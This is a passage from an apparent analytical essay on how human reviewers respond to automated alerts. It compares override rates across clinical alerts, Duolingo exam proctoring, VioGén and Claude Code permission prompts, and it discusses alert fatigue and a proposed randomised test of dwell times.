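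Clinicians could comply with the alert by doing nothing but had to make a phone call to disagree, so they complied more often whether or not the alert suited the patient. Exam proctors who had to phone a supervisor before rejecting an alert would likewise uphold more alerts, both right and wrong, and would reject more of both if they had to phone before upholding one. A 20-second wait on both buttons is far milder and doesn't favour either answer, so the trial is weak evidence about what such a wait would do. It is much better evidence for watching for side effects from the first month, even when everyone expects a change to help.

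The block also became less effective over time. Clinicians dropped the most orders in the first three months. The rate then declined steadily but was still higher than in the other group when the trial ended. A four-week test would have measured only the strongest part of the effect.

This decline probably has a different cause from the one in Claude Code. The 194 alerts went to 55 clinicians, an average of 3.5 each over about six months, and some may have been repeated attempts at the same order, so clinicians can't have tired of this alert by seeing it constantly. They may have learned the quickest way to bypass it, or they may have been tired of alerts in general. If they had learned to bypass it, showing it less often wouldn't have helped.

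### Override rates compared

Few live systems contain planted errors, but published override rates are available for several. The table includes some figures from earlier sections. For the rule-based alerts, a rejection means the clinician didn't follow the alert's recommendation.

| System | Reviewer | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **AI or statistical outputs** | | |
| Claude Code, permission prompts | Programmers | 7%, later 3% |
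| VioGén, domestic violence risk in Spain | Police officers | 5% |
| Duolingo, copy-typing alerts | Proctors | 9%, later 13% |
| Duolingo, plagiarism alerts | Proctors | About 10% |
| Claude Code, plans | Programmers | 39% |
| **Rule-based alerts** | | |
| Philadelphia drug alert, order blocked | Doctors and nurse practitioners | 43% |
| NYU Langone flu vaccine alert, original version | Nurses | 98% |

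The plagiarism figure comes from Duolingo, which reported that about 90% of proctors agreed with its detector when it found plagiarism. The company gave this as one reason proctors' decisions had become more consistent. Consistency is good for candidates only if the detector is right, since proctors who follow the same wrong alert also agree with one another.

The rates in the table may have explanations other than people trusting AI too much and simple rules too little. Many of the nurses thought they weren't allowed to order the vaccine, and Claude Code asks about many commands that are obviously harmless. The rates depend so much on what appears on the screen, and how often, that none of them would be a sensible target for another system.

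Even a single rejection can be hard to interpret. Lee gives the example of software that looks for headphones in exam recordings. Duolingo's screen used to ask proctors one yes-or-no question about each detection. If a candidate was wearing a hearing aid, the software had correctly spotted something that looked like an earphone, but the proctor would answer "no" to avoid penalising the candidate, so the record showed a detector error. Lee recommends asking separately whether the detection is correct and whether the candidate broke a rule. The opposite mistake occurs when someone accepts an AI's text and then rewrites most of it, because a log that records only the click will count the text as approved.

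Duolingo also tracks proctors' review time, according to its manual. It adjusts the average number of minutes for the type of decision and its accuracy. This is fairer than a fixed threshold because a proctor who finds cheating may need longer to document it. The company also tracks how often more and less experienced proctors overturn each other's decisions. The manual gives no results for either measure.

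### The missing live test

There appears to be no published randomised test of a response delay, a minimum dwell time or a confidence display in a live review system, though companies may have run such tests privately. Hospitals' published randomised tests varied other features of rule-based alerts, such as the wording at NYU Langone and the block in Philadelphia. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared a passive alert with one that clinicians had to answer. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised test of a confidence display with physicians, but used written cases instead of live patients.

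Duolingo could fill this gap with a few changes to its method. It could plant the same false alerts for all its proctors over the same weeks and set a 20-second minimum dwell time for a random half of the proctors. To measure F as well as H, it would need alerts it knew were correct. Belzak and colleagues suggest using simulated or confirmed cases of misconduct, and recordings of volunteers actually copying would work.
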